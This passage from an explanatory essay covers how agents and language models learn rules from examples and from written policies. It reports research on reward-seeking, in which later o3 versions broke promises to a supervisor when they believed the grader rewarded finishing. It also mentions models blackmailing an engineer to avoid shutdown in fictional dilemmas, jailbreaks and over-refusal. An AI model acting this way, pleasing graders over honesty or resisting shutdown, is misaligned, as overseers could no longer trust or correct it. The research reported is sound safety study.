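Even a perfect world model in Richens's sense contains no prohibitions. In this framework, anything the agent should or shouldn't do comes from the goal. The model might include the fact that opening the medicine cabinet gives patients access to drugs, and that some of them then take the wrong ones. But it would represent the cabinet door in the same way as any other door, by the probabilities of what happens when it is opened. A robot with such a model would represent the consequences of crossing the boundary, but not the rule itself. It also wouldn't represent where the boundary lies, unless it could work out which acts the rule was meant to prevent.

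The agent also need not use the information. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Their method uses only the agent's choices. A table that listed an act for every goal and every history would give the same choices as a robot that predicted outcomes, so the builders would extract the same probabilities from both. This is Quine's problem again, and solving it requires looking inside the system, as Nanda's group did with the network that adds.

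The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent's policy contains information about an action the agent always refuses to take. To find out what a robot's policy contains about opening the medicine cabinet, the builders would have to give it goals that require opening the cabinet many times. A robot that never opens the cabinet fails all of these goals. Its failure rate on them is 1, which makes the formula's denominator zero, so the formula no longer limits the error. The good average results in the experiment don't fill this gap, since an average over many transitions can hide a large error in one.

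The robot may still have the information, especially if it learned what is in the cabinet before its builders began to penalize it, but the theorem can't establish this. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, so it doesn't cover cases where harm is permanent, such as a patient dying of an overdose.

An agent needs even more knowledge to handle distribution shift. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues later showed that an agent can succeed at many goals in one unchanging environment without this causal knowledge. If the pharmacist always moves the red cross together with the medicines, a robot could succeed at every goal on the ward without any information about what would happen if a porter moved only the cross.

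### What an agent has to remember

In Richens's theorem the environment stays the same and only the goal changes. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that may be in any of several environments and isn't told which. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and an agent must pass through that state to do well in either, then a nearly optimal agent's memory must tend to differ between the two environments when it reaches that state. Otherwise the agent would make the same choice in both and do badly in at least one.

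They tested this with small networks in a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. In one version the "up" command leads up and "down" leads down, and in the other the two are swapped. A network without memory reached the right end in only 19 per cent of runs. Picking an arm at random would have given 50 per cent, but this network often ran out of time at the fork. Networks with some memory succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent of runs. A network without memory that received the version as an input always succeeded.

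Yamin and colleagues then tried to read the version from each network's internal activity. This worked no better than chance when the networks first arrived at the fork, but it worked at least 97 per cent of the time when networks with memory came back after trying one arm.

A second theorem shows that someone could also decode approximate transition probabilities from an agent's memory. But it assumes that the memory is already good enough to predict how well each act would do on a set of test goals, and those goals are about what happens next. Most of the conclusion therefore seems to come from the assumption. In the experiment, decoding helped but was far from perfect for the networks with memory that had to work out the version for themselves. In the best case, it reduced wrong predictions of the next position at the fork from 46 to 17 per cent.

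Suppose two hospital wards have identical doors, but one door leads to medicines and the other to linen. A robot that does well on both wards must have something in its memory that distinguishes them, but a trace of which lift it took would be enough. It needn't remember a rule or what the medicines can do.

The networks in the corridor identified which version they were in by trying an arm and seeing where it led. A robot that tested the white door the same way would have to break the rule to find out whether it applied. On a ward it had never visited, the robot would need other information before it first reached for the handle, such as a sign on the door or instructions from a nurse.

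## Whether rules learned in words hold better than rules learned from examples

If a nurse tells a new porter, "Don't open any door with a yellow sticker today," he can comply from the first door, without learning from reprimands. Hadley (1990), in *Connectionism, Rule Following, and Symbolic Manipulation*, argued that the neural networks of the time could not explain this ability. Their designers put rules into connections that took a long time to grow or train, but people can follow a rule with an unfamiliar structure almost as soon as they hear it. Hadley concluded that people quickly form an explicit representation of the rule and have a general mechanism for interpreting and following such rules. He thought explicit rule-following might therefore be common throughout human thinking.

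The argument from speed is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out networks. *A Connectionist Model Of Instruction Following* trained networks on a small language of instructions, which in one experiment described procedures for binary arithmetic. Training was slow, but afterwards the networks could immediately carry out an instructed procedure on pairs of binary numbers. Today's language models can likewise respond promptly to a typed request, which changes their activity but not their connection strengths. Hadley's last step is also doubtful, because the porter's response to the nurse doesn't show that he consults rules when he makes his verbs agree.

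Instructions clearly help an agent that has just arrived on an unfamiliar ward, but this does not show whether the agent will keep following an instructed rule when circumstances change.

### Instructed people when the rewards stop

In *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) had 55 college students press a button for rewards in two 32-minute sessions. Each session included two arrangements. Under one, every eighteenth press earned a reward, so faster pressing earned more. Under the other, a press earned a reward only if the student had waited at least six seconds since the last press. A student who pressed three times a second would earn a reward every six seconds under the first arrangement and nothing under the second.

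The experimenters told some students to press slowly, rapidly or both, and gave others no instructions about speed. In a final session, pressing earned nothing. Students who had not varied their speed to suit the two arrangements adjusted little when the rewards stopped. Among those who had varied it, the only ones who adjusted were those whose changes of speed could not have come from the instructions.

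Students who had followed accurate instructions and students who had worked out the pattern themselves could therefore behave alike for two sessions, but for different reasons, like the boys in Quine's two schools. Here the difference showed in the final session. The instructed students had also collected the rewards, but the rewards apparently had not controlled their pressing.

Later evidence points the same way, but Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020) call it preliminary. Their review, *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, screened 1,464 records and found 21 suitable studies of adults, most of which changed what earned points partway through a task. Only 11 allowed a usable comparison with people who had received no instructions. In those 11, people with instructions were more likely to keep doing what had earned points before the change. But none of the studies had checked that its uninstructed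 group was a fair comparison. For example, people who have to find out what works may get more practice at experimenting, which could help them notice a change whether or not they had a rule.

This insensitivity could be useful in an agent that has to keep to a prohibition, though psychologists usually treat it as a failing. The robot with a stored value of –8.75 became more willing to open the medicine cabinet after two harmless openings during cleaning. An agent that behaved like the instructed students would be less likely to change this way. But if its instructions still named the old cabinet, it would also be slower to notice that the pharmacist had moved the medicines to the linen cupboard.

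### Training a language model on written policies

Developers can teach a language model a rule without stating it. They train the model on sample answers, then have people rate the answers it produces, and adjust its connection strengths to make highly rated answers more likely. A rater may give an answer a low rating because it would help a poisoner, but the model receives only the rating. It might learn to avoid helping poisoners, or it might learn only to avoid the word "poison".

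OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a different method for the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The method teaches the models the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains them to reason about those policies when they work through a request. A model can then recall the relevant passage and draft an answer that complies with it. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, a second model also scores the answers against the written policies, and training uses these scores as rewards.

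According to the abstract of the accompanying paper, *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), the method made models harder to jailbreak, or get around their safety training with a cleverly designed prompt. It also made them refuse fewer harmless requests and helped their training carry over better to unfamiliar situations. The first two results are more informative together, because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. If it also refuses fewer harmless requests, it is probably better at telling them apart from harmful ones.

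These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the policies, because the models also learned to reason about safety before answering, which might help even without an exact text to recall. The method may also depend on how well a model reasons. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues examined detailed safety codes in openly available models, which typically reason less well than OpenAI's. They propose training such models on cases as well as rules.

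### Adding a rule or a reason to the examples

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) describe a small experiment that isolates the effect of a stated rule more cleanly. They trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems in which the final answer always appeared in a box. They wanted it to box its answers to every kind of question, including requests for gift advice. The examples fit both "box every answer" and "box the answers to mathematics problems", so they can't by themselves determine which rule the model should follow.

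In another version of the training, each answer began with a statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box. The table shows how often the model then boxed its answers to questions outside mathematics.

| Training | Answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| Examples with an irrelevant sentence | 21.5% to 62.5%, depending on the sentence |
| Examples with the rule | 94.5% |
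| Examples with the rule, but no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

The last row suggests that the model had learned to write the rule and then tended to follow it. When the researchers inserted the rule at the start of an answer themselves, the model also became more likely to use a box. The rule still worked when its position in the training answers varied, so it did not have to come first.

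The most effective irrelevant sentence was "This is one question from a larger set of problems," and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for its effect. The rule added 32 percentage points compared with that sentence and 73 compared with the least effective one. The rule's content evidently matters, but some of the improvement over examples alone may have another cause.

Reasons can also matter when the recommended action stays the same. In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on everyday advice that took animal suffering into account. In another version of the data, they kept the practical recommendations but replaced the concern for animals with ordinary practical reasons. On 200 new prompts, models trained on this version expressed less concern for animals than models trained on the original. Similarly, a robot might see a colleague leave the medicine cabinet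 shut "because the hinge is stiff" or "because a patient could take the wrong drug". The act is the same, but the robot can apply only the second reason to a bottle of morphine on a shelf.

De la Fuente and Conmy took the idea from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report about teaching models the reasons for good actions. The report followed earlier work in which models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents explaining a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good conduct. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the earlier documents. The method also substantially reduced harmful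 actions like those Kutasov and colleagues describe.

This is direct evidence that words can determine which rule is learned when the examples fit more than one. If two robots received identical penalties at a white medicine cabinet, documents about drug safety might lead one to avoid medicines, while documents about protecting fresh paint might lead the other to avoid white doors. But the words help only if they describe where the builders want the rule to apply. If the researchers had wanted boxes only in mathematics, the rule about boxes would have made the habit too broad.

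Explanations can help image classifiers too. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), classifiers that learned from explanations as well as examples almost always did best on test sets that followed the same rules as their training data. The paper concludes that these classifiers had learned the suggested reasons better.

However, stating a rule can interfere with learning from examples. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained a model to infer a rule from a few images with answers and apply it to a new image. When the training prompts left the rule unstated, the model improved by 17.0 and 22.0 points on two measures. When the prompts also stated the rule, it improved by only 12.1 and 12.3 points. Shuffling the answers in the examples also affected it less, because it had learned to read the rule and pay less attention to the examples. The instructed students likewise relied on what the experimenters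 had told them and adjusted less to what their presses earned. An agent that must sometimes work out an unwritten boundary may need to practice without being told the rule.

Rules learned from text can also fade. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models from Li's project further on harmless, unrelated material, and found that this could erase the behaviour while leaving the models' general ability intact. The behaviour survived better in models that had first trained on documents about the specification than in models that had trained only on examples of it. A sentence in the ward robot's memory would not fade this way, because retraining the arm doesn't change the file that holds it. A language model stores a learned sentence in the same connection strengths that later training will change.

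### Good conduct that depends on the grader

So far, the unintended rules have concerned features such as the colour of a cabinet. A capable model can also learn a more general rule, to do whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. Such a model behaves exactly as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they intend, so they can't tell from its training record whether it has learned this rule or the intended one.

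In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only the preferences and never showed a model acting on them.

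The researchers gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap in the grader's favour grew from 16 percentage points in the earlier version to 78 in the later one. If the later version had been following the wishes of OpenAI's leaders, the gap would have gone the other way. The later version often mentioned the grader's preferences in its written reasoning.

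The documents had to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things, because a model might otherwise infer that everyone wanted what the grader wanted. Models had done this in preliminary experiments that described only one party's preferences. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

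The pattern extended beyond the promise task. In 14 coding tests involving harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When two other parties disagreed, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released model behaved. After training on the documents, both copies of the earlier version also broke the promise much less often, perhaps because the documents had drawn attention to honesty in general.

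The version that kept its promise 91 per cent of the time looks trustworthy until its belief about the grader changes. This unintended rule is also harder to remove than a rule about white cabinets. The builders can discourage the colour rule by bringing in a grey medicine cabinet and penalizing the robot for opening it. But a robot that avoids whatever its builders penalize will avoid the grey cabinet too. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about training on more varied situations. If the grader scores every new situation correctly, both rules earn the same rewards, so training can't favour the intended one. The difference may appear only when the model believes that no grader is present or that the grader is wrong.

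Written policies alone don't remove this problem. In deliberative alignment, a grader model scores the answers against the policies, so a model whose only goal was a high score would also recall and follow the policies during training. Højmark and colleagues cite a study by Bronson Schoen and others in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

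### Whether the stated rule is the one in force

When developers report that a model has learned a written rule, they may mean that the rule was stated in the training data, that the model can state it, or that it guides what the model does. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Training records can show whether the data included the rule in words, but not how the rule affected the model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, plays a crucial role in their training, but Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it.

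A model that can state what it learned may still not act on it. In early experiments, training on Højmark and colleagues' invented documents reliably changed how models answered direct questions about the parties' preferences, but the models often didn't recall these new beliefs during tasks. Even after the researchers changed the training to make the beliefs more prominent, models seldom recalled them in some settings. This gap differs from the one in models' descriptions of their own habits, because here the models correctly reported a fact but didn't use it.

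To show that a rule guides a model, researchers have to change the rule and see whether the behaviour changes too. The experiment with boxed answers comes close, because inserting the sentence made boxes more likely. In Li's experiment, different documents led to different values, but the models may not have recalled the documents when acting. The documents may have left only an inner structure that corresponds to the specification, in which case the guidance would be tacit.

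The later version of o3 shows that a model can also follow a rule nobody intended to teach it. Its developers presumably never instructed it to please the grader, yet changing what it believed about the grader changed whether it kept its word. If someone had asked this version about its values, it might have recited a sentence about honesty, which would have predicted its behaviour only while it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

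### Where written rules run out

Even a written rule that guides the robot has gaps. "Never open the medicine cabinet" doesn't cover asking a porter to open it. The builders could add that case and many others, but as the regress of interpretation showed, someone or something would still have to apply the longer text to each new situation. McDowell also doubted that any code could completely capture good judgement.

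OpenAI gave a similar reason when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. The revision groups the guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. It still keeps rules alongside judgement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries as well as considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.

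The revised text also warns against too much judgement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages saying that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not anticipate, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. The model may point out consequences a person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision already made. On the ward, the robot could warn a nurse about the bottle of morphine on the shelf, but it should not open the medicine cabinet just because it has concluded that she would want it to. Mowshowitz also notes a new provision against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which would cover asking the porter.

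A firm rule is easier to check than judgement, and a convincing story is less likely to get someone around it. Judgement can handle cases that no written rule covers, but a trained model's judgement also comes from training, so it can rest on a proxy cue as a simple habit can. A model might learn that requests in medical language are usually legitimate, and then give drugs to anyone who sounds like a doctor.

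Developers who want to teach judgement therefore still have to choose good examples. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revised Spec is that in many of its new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The white medicine cabinet had the same defect, since its colour and its contents were both reasons to leave it shut. A better way to teach the robot would be to pair a grey medicine cabinet with a white linen cupboard, explain why only one is off limits, and include some trials in which the robot has no reason to think anyone is scoring it.
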